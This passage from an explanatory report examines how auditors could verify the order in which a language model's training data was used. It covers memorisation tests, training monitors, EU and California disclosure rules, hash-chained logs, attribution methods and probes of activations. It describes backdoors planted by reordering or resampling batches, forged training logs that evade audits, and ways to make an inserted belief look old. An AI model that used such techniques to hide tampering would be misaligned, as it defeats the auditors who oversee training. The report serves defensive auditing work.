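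An exact replay of training would reveal a single swapped batch, unless the swap happened to leave the weights identical. But a match only confirms that the developer followed the declared order. The replay would still match if that order came from a seed search or from a curriculum with a hidden purpose.

### Testing an order through what the model remembers

A model usually predicts a text better just after training on it, and the advantage fades as training continues. An auditor can use this to test a claimed order without retraining the model. Choi and colleagues measure memorisation as the model's average loss on texts it has never seen, minus its loss on a given training text. They then calculate how much this difference rises from one checkpoint to the next.

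To test whether a group of texts belongs to a given segment, an auditor can compare each text's rise with the median rise for the whole training set. If the claim is false, about half the texts should be above the median, and in a sample of 100, 65 or more would be above it only about 0.2% of the time. Checking 1% of the data in every segment, together with the other tests, took 1.3% as much compute as the training run.

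The test can place a text only between two checkpoints. In Choi and colleagues' main experiment, a version of GPT-2 trained for 18,000 updates, with a checkpoint every 1,000. The test could detect staging that moved texts from one block of 1,000 updates to another, but it would miss any strict reordering or regrouping within a block. On their smallest model, the test worked less well late in training, as the learning rate fell, and an attacker may prefer to act then. On a model with a billion parameters, the pattern stayed clear to the end of training.

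Some signs of resampling are easier to detect than others. A related test estimates how many of the claimed examples the developer left out, and it could distinguish an honest run from one that skipped 5% of them. Hidden extra data are harder to find because the auditor doesn't know which texts to test. Replaying the affected segment revealed them, but Choi and colleagues say their defences would miss a modest amount added to a few segments. The defences might therefore miss the 80 or so extra batches in the 2021 backdoor attack. The researchers also say the method can't yet detect an inserted backdoor.

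An auditor without any checkpoints could test the finished model. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) take a sample of training texts, measure the probability the model assigns to each, and correlate these scores with the texts' positions in the training order. Subtracting an unrelated model's scores for the same texts helps correct for some texts being easier to predict than others.

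The test is designed to show whether one model derives from another. If a company secretly builds a product on somebody's open model, the product should still show slightly stronger memorisation of that model's later training texts than of earlier ones. The researchers tried the test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. In all but six, a correlation as strong as the one observed would occur by chance at most about once in 100 million times.

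The same calculation could test a developer's claim about the order of its training data. The correlation should be positive if the claimed order is true and close to zero if it is an unrelated shuffle. The effect on any single text is weak, so the test needs many texts. For example, with a correlation of 0.01, it would take about 315,000 texts to reach the one-in-100-million level.

This test would expose a developer who published a completely false order, but not one who made a small change. If 1% of the texts had actually appeared at unrelated positions, the correlation would drop by only about 1% of its value, which is well within the noise. The test also assumes that the developer shuffled the data. In a curriculum that runs from hard texts to easy ones, a model would assign higher probability to later texts even if it had never trained on them. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest applying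 the test within each phase of training, where the data are normally shuffled, but then it can't check how the developer arranged the phases.

### Warning signs during training

LeDoux proposes watching for manipulation while training is under way. The share of the gradient that depends on order is useless for this, since it was nearly the same for all four of his orders. He suggests four other signals:

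- the similarity between the gradients of successive batches;
- the amplification ratio, which compares the length of the optimizer's actual step with that of a plain SGD step;
- how evenly the optimizer spreads its effective learning rate across the weights;
- the Hessian Rayleigh quotient, which measures how sharply the loss curves in a particular direction.

Some of these differed considerably between his runs. The average amplification ratio was 246 for the fixed random order, 175 for the stride order, 101 for fresh shuffles and 58 for the sort by answer. The effective learning rates varied more from weight to weight under fresh shuffling than under any other order. On a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), the similarity between the whole-epoch gradients of successive epochs ranged from −0.97 to 0.96 with the sort by answer, but only from −0.21 to 0.50 with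 fresh shuffles.

It is unclear whether these signals reflect the order of the data or how well the network was learning. The two orders with the highest amplification ratios were the only two with which the network solved the task. A network that is solving its task has different gradients from one that is stuck, whatever the order of its data. A fairer comparison would use runs that all succeed, such as those on the smaller arithmetic problem, where fresh shuffling also worked. The full measurements also come from only one run per order.

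LeDoux acknowledges that nobody has established how often the signals would raise false alarms, which matters a great deal if manipulation is rare. If one training run in 1,000 were manipulated, a monitor that caught every manipulated run but also flagged 1% of normal runs would raise about ten false alarms for every correct one.

Legitimate curricula would probably add to the false alarms, since they also give successive batches something in common. An attack that changed only the last few batches might not trigger the monitor, because the signals LeDoux describes build up when an order stays consistent over many updates. For now, an alarm would mainly be a reason to replay the part of the run where it occurred.

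## What would provenance records have to contain?

An auditor can replay part of a training run only if the developer kept a record of which examples entered each update. The European Union's AI Act and California's law on training data both focus on where the data came from, and neither requires such a record.

Lu and colleagues trained two OLMo branches on the same web and safety text, in opposite orders. The branches are a useful test for these rules, because a rule that covers order should produce different records for the two.

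### What developers must disclose

*Annex XI* of the EU's AI Act lists the technical documentation required for general-purpose AI models. Providers must describe the training process and its main design choices, and say how long training took. They must also give the type and provenance of the data, the number of data points, and how they obtained, selected and cleaned the data. Providers of models with systemic risk must add details of their evaluations, adversarial testing and adaptations such as fine-tuning. The list doesn't mention the order of the training data. A careful provider might describe the two OLMo stages under "training process", but leaving them out would probably still comply.

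Providers must also publish a summary of their training data, using a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, but the template has no field for which data each stage used. Its dates are mostly dates of collection, not of training. Providers tick one of three boxes for the amount of text, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They don't have to give the exact mix of sources. The two OLMo branches would have identical summaries.

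The template does show the order of training data when one company modifies another's model. If the company becomes the provider of the modified model, it must name the original and summarise only the data it added. The two summaries together show which data came later. But a company that trains a model and then modifies it can put all the data in one summary.

Of the EU documents, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* comes closest to covering order. It is part of a code of practice that companies can choose whether to join, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The form has a field for the "main steps or stages" of training, with a recommended length of 400 words. The example answer describes one pass over a large pretraining corpus, followed by ten epochs on human preferences. The developer of the OLMo branches would give different answers for them in this field if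 it thought of the two blocks of text as stages.

But only regulators can see that field, and only if they ask. Companies that build products on the model don't receive it, although they might fine-tune a model whose refusals are unusually fragile.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013, now section 3111 of the Civil Code, has required developers to publish a 12-item summary of their training data, including the dates they first used the datasets in development. If a run began in March and its mathematics data has a first-use date of October, readers can tell that the mathematics came late.

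A first-use date is still a weak clue to the order of the training data. If a developer used a little mathematics throughout the run but saved most of it for the end, the date would be March, when the run began. Short stages can also share a date. At K2-Horizon's batch size, each 500-million-token block in the OLMo experiment would take about 25 updates, so both blocks could have the same first-use date, whichever came first. Published summaries can be much vaguer. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes one from OpenAI that groups the data across its systems into a few broad sources.

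| Document | Mandatory? | Who sees it | Stages | Dates | Order of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XI | Yes | Regulators | Only as part of the training process | Length of training | No |
| EU public summary | Yes | Everyone | All covered, but not separated | Collection | No |
| Model Documentation Form | No | Regulators, with some fields for customers | Main stages | Length of training | No |
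| AB 2013 | Yes | Everyone | No | Collection and first use | No |

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, but left Annex XI unchanged (Council of the European Union, 2026). According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a legal guide to the changes, the AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, gained powers to request information and run evaluations. It might use them to request a log of the training order, but a developer who never kept one could not provide it.

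### Why a hash of the dataset is not enough

Security agencies have focused on protecting the data itself. In May 2025, agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on AI data security. The advice covers risks from development to operation, according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre* (2025) reports that the agencies recommend a cryptographically signed database of where data came from. Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases best practices for AI data security* adds that organisations should use digital signatures to authenticate trusted revisions.

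These measures rely on hashes, which are good at detecting edits to a file. But a hash of the six pet photographs from the first section would be the same for all 90 ways of batching them in an epoch, and for all 3,375 epochs that resampling allows. If the photographs are stored in a single file, the hash also depends on their order in that file, but this doesn't help because the data loader normally shuffles them after reading it.

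A signed manifest lists every file with its hash, and whoever vouches for the list signs it. An auditor can use it to check thousands of files separately and find the one that changed. But it still doesn't record the order in which the data was used in training.

An AI bill of materials extends the manifest to the whole system. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what one should contain, including the author's signature, a hash of the model's weights and the model's lineage, such as the earlier model it was fine-tuned from. Lineage records a sequence of models, much as the EU summaries do when a model changes hands. The timestamps are less useful here because they show when the document, the system or the model was last updated, not when any data entered training. The list also includes an entry for datasets, which covers their identity and provenance over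 the model's whole life, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*.

Bills of materials for ordinary software could also help document the code that chooses the order. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which agencies from several countries wrote together, updated the standard list in July. The additions include a hash for each component, according to the Australian agency ASD's ACSC (2026). If the developer included a hash of the data loader, it would show which version ran. But training code doesn't usually ship with the finished model, so a bill of materials for the product could easily omit it.

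To cover order, a developer has to hash the sequence of updates. One way is a hash chain, in which each new hash depends on the one before:

new hash = hash of (previous hash, identifiers in this batch, learning rate)

Swapping two batches changes every hash from that point on, so the last hash identifies the entire history. A developer could add it to a G7 bill of materials, perhaps in the entry for training properties.

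### What a sufficient record would contain

A model with 32 billion weights, for example, might be trained on 10 trillion tokens, split into about 2.4 billion sequences of 4,096 tokens each. With 1,024 sequences in a batch, training would take about 2.4 million updates. The table lists the parts of a record that would let an auditor detect all four kinds of ordering and a manipulated learning rate.

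| Part of the record | What an auditor could miss without it | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence identifiers, in order of use | Strict reordering, resampling and staging | 20 GB |
| Batch boundaries | Regrouping | 19 MB |
| A hash of each sequence | Text edited under an old identifier | 78 GB |
| Seed, sampler code and software versions | A departure from the planned order | Small |
| Stage boundaries and data sources | The purpose of a change in the data | Small |
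| Learning rate at each update, and optimizer settings | A shift in how much each stretch of data counts | 19 MB |
| Restarts and discarded updates | Batches that never affected the final weights | Small |
| Checkpoints with optimizer memory | A false log | 384 GB each |

The list of identifiers takes eight bytes per sequence, or 19.5 GB. The text, stored at four bytes per token, takes 40 TB, about 2,000 times as much. Four bytes per identifier would also be enough, since four bytes can distinguish 4.3 billion sequences. Repeats and omissions don't need separate entries, because an auditor can count how often each identifier appears.

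An auditor needs both the random seed and the recorded order of the training data to compare the planned order with the recorded one. The auditor also needs the software versions, because a new version of a library can produce a different shuffle from the same seed.

Each identifier must also always refer to the same text. "Sequence 1,000,000" refers to different text if somebody changes the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) or the code that cuts documents into sequences. Recording a 32-byte hash of each sequence solves this, and the developer calculates each hash only once, however many times the sequence appears in training.

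Checkpoints would take up most of the storage. To resume training exactly, a checkpoint needs the weights and AdamW's two running averages, which comes to 12 bytes per weight if each number takes four bytes. A thousand checkpoints would fill 384 TB, almost 20,000 times the size of the list of identifiers. The storage required is therefore a fair objection to keeping checkpoints, but not to recording the order of the training data.

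Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of entry because it has no fixed dataset for an identifier to point to. The log would have to store each attempt itself, along with its score and the update it was used in.

### What open projects have made possible

Some developers already publish their data order. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues did so for the *Pythia* (2023) models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model in a series was trained on the same data in the same order, and the release includes 154 checkpoints per model and tools that reconstruct each batch. A list of the sequence identifiers for 143,000 updates of 1,024 sequences each would take up about 1.2 GB. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues released the data, code and checkpoints for *OLMo* (2024), and the project also provides index files that let anyone look up the contents of a given batch.

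The Pythia team used this to test the effect of different late data. They went back to earlier checkpoints, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the text that followed, and repeated the last 7% or 21% of training. The altered models showed less gender bias on the targeted tests. The experiment changed the content of the data, but knowing the order let the team hold everything else fixed without retraining from the start.

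They also found little sign that a text's position in the training order affected the chance that the finished model could recite it. This is compatible with the results of Kuditipudi and colleagues, who found that models remember later texts slightly better, because few of the small differences in probability they measured would be large enough to make a model recite anything.

In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), Lesci, Meister and colleagues used the order of Pythia's training data to compare texts that a model had just trained on with texts it had not yet trained on. They found that memorisation depended on the order of the data and on the learning rate. They could not have done this with only a list of the datasets.

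These releases show that keeping and publishing such a record is practical, at least for a developer whose data are already public. Outsiders mostly take it on trust that the published order is accurate, though a test like that of Kuditipudi and colleagues would expose a completely false order.

### Can a developer forge the record afterwards?

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022), Thudi, Jia and colleagues, who were studying data deletion, showed how to produce a false training log for a real model. Suppose a person asks a company to remove their photograph from a model's training data. The company could retrain the model without the photograph, or it could leave the model unchanged and produce a log in which the photograph never appears.

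To forge the log, the company takes each update that used the photograph, tries many batches that don't contain it, and picks the one whose update lands closest to the real next checkpoint. Shumailov used the same kind of search to plant backdoors in 2021. The search should be easier here, because the forger is imitating an ordinary batch and not a poisoned one. In tests on image classifiers, the forged updates came so close to the real ones that an auditor who allows for small hardware differences could accept them.

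Somebody hiding a manipulated order could do the same, perhaps by logging five carefully chosen batches at the end of a run as five unremarkable ones. A large manipulation would probably be harder to disguise. If the log for an OLMo branch listed web text where the model had trained on safety text, the gradients would likely be inconsistent with the log at almost every update.

Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues replied in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) with conditions under which a different batch provably can't produce *exactly* the same weights. Those conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled, including ones that the earlier method would have classed as forgeable. The two papers disagree because Thudi and colleagues counted a near match as a forgery, while Baluta and colleagues required an exact one. Baluta's group also found that small errors can grow during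 training until the final models are noticeably different.

Exact forgery is hard because two different batches of the same size can have the same average gradient only if some combination of the individual examples' gradients cancels to exactly zero. This can't happen when the gradients are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. For a classifier with ten million weights and 50,000 photographs, the gradients can all be independent. For a model with a billion weights and 2.4 billion sequences, they can't, since there can't be more independent gradients than weights. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the larger model, though forgery still isn't easy, because the forger has to find two whole batches that match.

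The reply helps most when the auditor can replay training exactly. If the auditor has to accept approximate matches, the forger can use that tolerance. Frequent checkpoints only partly solve the problem. They narrow down where a false entry could be, but the auditor restarts from genuine weights at each one, so the errors a false entry causes have less chance to grow large enough to detect.

Developers can make a training record harder to forge by publishing a hash of the planned data order before training begins. A forger needs the real weights from before and after an update to search for a batch that matches it. Those weights don't exist when the hash is published, so the forger has nothing to match. The developer can't rewrite the log later without changing its hash.

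Developers often change their plans partway through training, as Hugging Face did when SmolLM2 fell behind in mathematics. A hash chain allows for this. The developer could publish the latest hash every 1,000 updates, totalling about 76 kilobytes over the 2.4-million-update run. A forger would then have only the time between two publications to find matches. Trying 300 candidates for each of 1,000 updates takes 300,000 gradient calculations, so keeping up would require hundreds of times the computing power of the training run. Forging only five of those updates would take 1,500 calculations, which is much more feasible.

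The auditor still has to replay some of the training, because a developer could commit to one order and train on another from the beginning.

### Who should see the order?

The case for making the order public rests largely on research on Pythia and OLMo. When the order is public, outsiders can test claims that a developer has no interest in testing. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues more broadly, about training data in general, that large companies control what the public can learn about how their systems work and that disclosure laws can reduce that control.

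Developers compete partly on how they order their data, and a full log would reveal how often they repeated each source, when they introduced it and how they changed course when something went wrong. The European Commission designed its public summary to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". A public log could also help attackers. The *Hubble* experiments found that models tend to memorise texts more strongly when they see them late in training, so an attacker could use the log to choose which private texts to try to extract first.

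A court case over AB 2013, California's training data transparency law, may decide how far US states can go in requiring disclosure. The AI company xAI argues that the law violates its freedom of speech and would force it to give up trade secrets. Popular AI reports that xAI thinks even a partial account of its sources could help rivals. California replies that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies working to comply.

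High-level summaries are already this contentious, so a law requiring every developer to publish a full order log would meet much more opposition. The evidence of harm would give it little support. The only backdoors anyone has planted by choosing the data order were in small classifiers and relied on resampling. The OLMo result concerns two large blocks of text and a one-billion-parameter model. Nobody has reported an attack of this kind on a commercial model.

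That is a reason not to demand publication, but developers should still keep the record, because the order takes little space to store and nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. A developer can publish the hashes, which reveal nothing about the data, and show the log itself only to an auditor or regulator. The EU already has a channel for this, since the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect whatever a provider submits through the Model Documentation Form. If the developer arranges the hashes in a tree, an auditor can check one segment without seeing the rest.

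Developers should be more open about training stages than about individual examples, because there is better evidence that stages matter and a short description of them gives away less. Lu and colleagues already recommend that developers report what a model was trained on last. For each stage, a developer could give the main sources, the number of tokens and the learning-rate range. These few lines would distinguish the two OLMo branches, and they would be most useful to the customers who currently can't see the form's field on training stages.

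## Can a behaviour be traced to order and not to content?

A complete training record shows what a model trained on and when, but not which part of the training caused a particular behaviour. Suppose a model approves loans too readily whenever an application mentions a certain town, and the record shows that a block of property adverts from that town came last in training. The adverts might have had this effect anywhere in the training order, or only because they came last. The developer should remove them if they would have had the effect anywhere, but reshuffling the data might be enough if the effect depended on their coming last.

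### Why classical methods ignore position

Data attribution is the study of how individual training examples affect a model's behaviour. Researchers usually want to know what the model would do if it had trained without a given example. They could measure this directly by retraining once for every example, but that would take far too much compute, so they estimate it from gradients.

The best-known estimate is the influence function, which comes from statistics:

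change in test loss after removing an example ≈ (1 / number of examples) × test gradient × inverse of the Hessian × example's gradient

The test gradient is the gradient of the loss on the input under investigation, and the Hessian describes the average loss over the whole dataset. The calculation takes all of these from the finished model and nothing from earlier in training. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that two identical examples therefore get the same score, even if one came at the start of training and the other at the end.

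This would be reasonable if training always ended at a single point of lowest loss, because order would then not affect the final weights. In the one-weight model used earlier, the combined loss of batches A and B is lowest at w = −0.5. At that point, the influence function estimates that removing A would lower w by 0.375 (the true figure is 0.5), whichever batch came first. But a single pass from w = 0 at a learning rate of 0.1 ends far from that point, and removing A then lowers w by 0.07 if A came first and by 0.13 if A came last.

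### Following the path of training

Wang and colleagues estimate the effect of removing an example from the exact step at which the model trained on it, with everything else in its original place. For plain SGD, the formula is:

change in test loss ≈ learning rate × test gradient × (product, over all later steps, of 1 − learning rate × that step's Hessian) × example's gradient when the model trained on it

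In the one-weight model, A's gradient moves w by 0.1. If B comes next, its Hessian of 3 shrinks that effect to 0.1 × (1 − 0.1 × 3) = 0.07, which matches the figure above.

Only the test gradient depends on the test input, so Wang and colleagues calculate the rest once for each training example and store it in compressed form as a "data value embedding". For Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of the Pile, the embeddings took up 171 GB. The method processed 668 examples per second, compared with 42 for the fastest implementation of influence functions. It is faster because it reuses gradients saved during training, so a developer has to plan for it before training starts.

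The scores were checked by retraining a small digit classifier many times, leaving out one example each time and keeping the batches in the same order. The embeddings agreed closely with the retraining results, while influence functions correlated with those results only very weakly.

The method also shows that an early example loses influence if similar examples follow it. This makes a backdoor's origin harder to find. If 250 similar poisoned documents planted the backdoor together, removing any one of them might change almost nothing, so each could get a low score.

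In the Pythia model, average influence was very high briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end. But Wang and colleagues divided each batch's score by its learning rate. Under a schedule that lowers the rate, the late batches would have less influence than this pattern suggests.

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, reduce the cost in another way. Following every step exactly requires the weights from every step, and the largest model they knew of that anyone had analysed like this had 300,000 weights. Their method, Source, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient, Hessian and learning rate as constant within each. It then estimates how much of an earlier change survives a segment:

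surviving share = exp(−learning rate × number of steps × curvature)

The formula applies separately to each direction in weight space. Over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, a change in a direction with curvature 5 shrinks to 0.7% of its original size, while a change in a direction with curvature 0.1 keeps 90%. An early change can therefore last if moving in that direction barely changes the loss on later data.

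With six checkpoints, Source takes six times as much computation as influence functions. Bae and colleagues tested it on models with up to 120 million weights. It generally predicted the results of retraining better than existing methods, including when a model trained on one dataset and then on another. But Source averages over each segment and doesn't account for where in a segment an example appeared, so it can help trace the effects of staging but not those of strict reordering within a segment.

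The optimizer also matters, and the data value embedding assumes plain SGD rather than AdamW. *OptiSelect* (2026) cites earlier work that consistently chose better fine-tuning data by accounting for Adam's running averages.

### Removing data and moving data are different tests

*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the final model would differ if the updates from one stage of training had never happened. Its scores take account of momentum, weight decay and the learning-rate schedule. On a three-stage face-classification task, the scores had correlations of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84 with the results of actually skipping each stage. An adapted version of the data value embedding had correlations of 0.44, 0.63 and 0.42.

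The proven upper limit on the error grows exponentially with the number of steps after the stage begins, so early stages are the hardest to assess. The scores were also worse at identifying poisoned batches when the poison was spread evenly through training, the arrangement that worked best for attackers in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier.

All these methods estimate what happens when some training data is left out. If skipping the final block of adverts removes the loan behaviour, the block was necessary for it. But skipping the block removes both its content and its late position, so the result can't show which of them mattered. Testing the effect of position requires keeping the adverts and moving them earlier in training.

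*Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* addresses this second question because its method needs only one training run to compare candidate orders. The method uses a formula that approximates how each Adam update would change if the model had reached that batch with slightly different weights.

The researchers compared their estimates of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with the results of retraining a 636-million-parameter model. With 128 batches, the average error was 0.037 for the simpler version of the method and 0.028 for the more detailed one. Guessing at random within the range of the true results gave an error of 0.058. Both versions did better than guessing, but the method estimates average performance and might easily miss a response to a rare trigger.

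It also needs the gradient of every batch at every checkpoint. For 128 batches, that means 16,384 gradients, which is worthwhile for comparing many orders. The researchers report that it is up to 132.6 times as fast as retraining. For the 1.1 million updates of K2-Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model, it would need about 1.2 trillion gradients, as many as in 1.1 million complete training runs.

### Influence that changes with the shuffle

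Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small digit classifier twice, swapping only the positions of two images from the same class. One image got a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Across random shuffles, three standard attribution methods often disagreed about which examples mattered most.

Panda and colleagues treat this variation as noise and count an example as influential only if removing it changes the model more than training randomness normally would. Wang and colleagues try to measure what an example did in one particular run. Comparing the two kinds of score could help an auditor. If an example is influential under nearly every shuffle, its content is enough to explain the effect. If it matters in only a few runs, its position or some other random feature of those runs must also have contributed.

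An average over many runs can hide this difference. Panda and colleagues describe two examples with the same average effect: removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the other raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a dataset as producing a range of possible models, and measures how removing an example changes that range. In one small test, removing a single example barely moved the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

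Hidden behaviour could depend on both content and order. If training on a dataset produces an unwanted response in one shuffle out of five, the content determines the one-in-five chance, and the shuffle helps determine whether a particular model has the response.

Behaviour is harder still to trace in reinforcement learning. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that removing one attempt changes the model, which then produces different attempts later, so an auditor can't simply delete one entry from the log and keep the rest.

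In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to plant a known behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then tested whether attribution methods could find the attempts that had taught it. Ranking training steps by gradient size, without any information about the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. On two of three seeds, it matched or beat the best method that did use such information. After Nautiyal controlled for the text's fluency, the results for individual attempts varied from seed to seed.

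### Varying content and order separately

The most direct test is to retrain the model while varying content and order independently. In the simplest version, one block of training data contains either the suspect material, X, or the same amount of neutral text, and the block comes either early or last. Researchers train several models for each of the four combinations, reshuffling the remaining data each time and using a separate seed to set the starting weights.

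If content alone matters, X will produce the behaviour in both positions. If position alone matters, the behaviour will appear whenever the block comes last, whatever it contains. A third possibility is that X has an effect only when it comes last. The table gives made-up rates of the behaviour for this third case.

| Contents of the block | Block early | Block last |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0% | 80% |
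| Neutral text | 0% | 0% |

Replacing X with neutral text removes the behaviour, and so does moving X earlier. The engineer who scheduled the data and whoever supplied X can therefore blame each other, and each would be right that the behaviour needed the other's contribution.

Statisticians call this an interaction. They normally divide the variation between the four cells into parts due to content, order and their interaction. Here each part is exactly a third, so the calculation doesn't identify a main cause.

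The shares also depend on which arrangements the researchers test. If they add a third arrangement, with the block mixed evenly through training, and the behaviour never appears there either, the shares become 20% for content, 40% for order and 40% for the interaction. Neither X nor the way the model learns has changed. A claim that order was "40% responsible" would therefore mean little without a list of the arrangements tested.

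The effect of order always depends partly on content, because reordering identical examples does nothing. It is more useful to claim that a particular order makes the behaviour more likely than ordinary shuffles of the same content do. Researchers can test this without deciding how much of the behaviour comes from order and how much from content. In the OLMo branches trained on the same text in opposite orders, for example, the safety text protected refusals much better when it came last.

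### How many runs are enough?

Shuffling adds noise to any such experiment. To measure this noise, Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two mixtures of mathematics and code, one split 50/50 and the other 70/30. Each run had 512 AdamW updates and trained a small set of added weights. He used 25 shuffle seeds for each mixture and measured the loss on a fixed set of new text.

In the table, noise is the standard deviation across shuffles of the same mixture. The sign-change rate is how often comparing a single shuffle of each mixture would give a difference with the opposite sign to the average difference. The last column gives the number of runs calculated with Sweeney's formula, which is explained below.

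| Learning rate | Average gap | Noise | Sign-change rate | Runs needed per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | +0.00159 | 0.00111 | 16.5% | 8 |
| 0.0001 | +0.00083 | 0.00168 | 33.0% | 65 |
| 0.0002 | −0.00127 | 0.00422 | 43.7% | 174 |

At the highest learning rate, comparing one run of each mixture was little better than tossing a coin. Even the average of 25 runs has a standard error of about 0.0012, almost as large as the gap itself, so the apparent reversal at that rate could be due to chance.

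The formula for the number of runs is:

runs per side = 15.7 × (noise / gap)²

At the middle learning rate, the noise is 0.00168 and the gap is 0.00083, a ratio of about 2.02. Squaring that and multiplying by 15.7 gives 64.3, so each side needs 65 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level. Halving the gap would quadruple the number of runs needed.

Testing for an interaction takes more runs because it compares two differences, which combines the noise of four cells instead of two. Detecting an interaction of 0.00083 at the same noise level would take 129 runs per cell, or 516 in total.

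These mixtures differed only slightly in their effect on the loss. A strong planted behaviour would be much easier to detect. If it appeared in 80% of runs with the chosen order and 20% of runs with ordinary shuffles, the same formula would give about seven runs per side. Distinguishing 5% from 1% would take about 280 runs per side. The test must measure the behaviour itself rather than the average loss.

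### When a model can be trained only once

Developers of the largest models can't afford 65 full runs, or even seven. With one run, they can't estimate the noise, because they have nothing to compare the result with. They can say that a behaviour appeared after training on data in a certain order, but not that the order made it more likely.

If the suspicious data came late, investigators could branch from a late checkpoint, as in a seed search. With 1% of the run remaining, 65 branches per side would take about as much compute as 1.3 full runs. This tests the order of the final stretch for a model with that history, so the result might not apply to a model trained from different starting weights. If the data came early, the branches would have to start early too, which would save much less compute.

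An auditor who can replay training exactly can also test whether order mattered for the existing model by moving the suspicious batches, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the behaviour disappears. If it does, the original order was necessary for the behaviour in that run.

Even then, the behaviour might be so fragile that moving any batches would remove it. So the auditor should also try several random swaps of the same size. If these remove the behaviour just as often, the suspicious order is not special.

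### Do models keep a record of when they learned something?

An auditor might find another clue in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. *Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) found that these numbers partly indicate how recently a model learned about something.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages on questions and answers about famous people. Each person appeared in only one stage, under an invented alias such as a random string of letters, so the model couldn't rely on what it already knew about them. After the last stage, they asked a new kind of question about each alias and recorded the model's activations. When they averaged the activations for each stage and plotted them along a suitable direction, the six averages lay in the order of training, roughly on a straight line.

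They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell from the activations whether an alias came from the first stage or the last. The probe was correct more than 90% of the time on aliases it had not been trained on. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart, especially early ones. The researchers also fine-tuned a two-stage version of the model to identify which stage an alias came from, and it answered correctly for 79.8% of new aliases.

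Several checks support the result. The probes did no better than chance when the model had trained on all the data mixed together from the start, when it had not been fine-tuned, or when the researchers shuffled the probe's labels. The effect remained at most positions in the text when the researchers matched the two groups on the size and spread of their activations, or on the model's confidence. They also found it in Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, where they trained only a small set of added weights, the probes were about 85% accurate.

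The signal, however, is only an imprecise record of when the model was trained on each stage. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues retrained the model on an earlier stage's data, that stage's aliases moved to the "most recent" end. Training on one stage for 15 epochs instead of five also made its aliases look more recent. After another 30 epochs on all the data mixed together, the probe could still separate the first stage from the last, but with only about 63% accuracy.

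To use this method to date a suspicious behaviour, an auditor would need a probe trained on material whose place in the training order is known. The auditor could then check whether a suspected trigger phrase produced activations more like those of early or late material. But frequent repetition could make an early phrase look late. And if the attacker had planted the backdoor with ordinary examples, as in the 2021 attack, the trigger would have no training date because it would never have appeared in the training data.

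The method is also much weaker for individual examples. When two training stages used the same aliases but different questions, probes identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and this signal disappeared after mixed training. All the experiments used fine-tuning on fairly artificial data, so it is unknown whether the method could recover the order of pretraining data.

An attacker might also be able to mislead an auditor by disguising when the model learned something. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest developing ways to make an inserted belief look as if the model learned it long ago, in case models can tell that a belief is new and resist it. An attacker could use the same techniques. For now, a probe could at most suggest which part of training to replay first. Even if the probe gave the right date, the auditor would still have to move the data to another point in training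 to find out whether the timing mattered.
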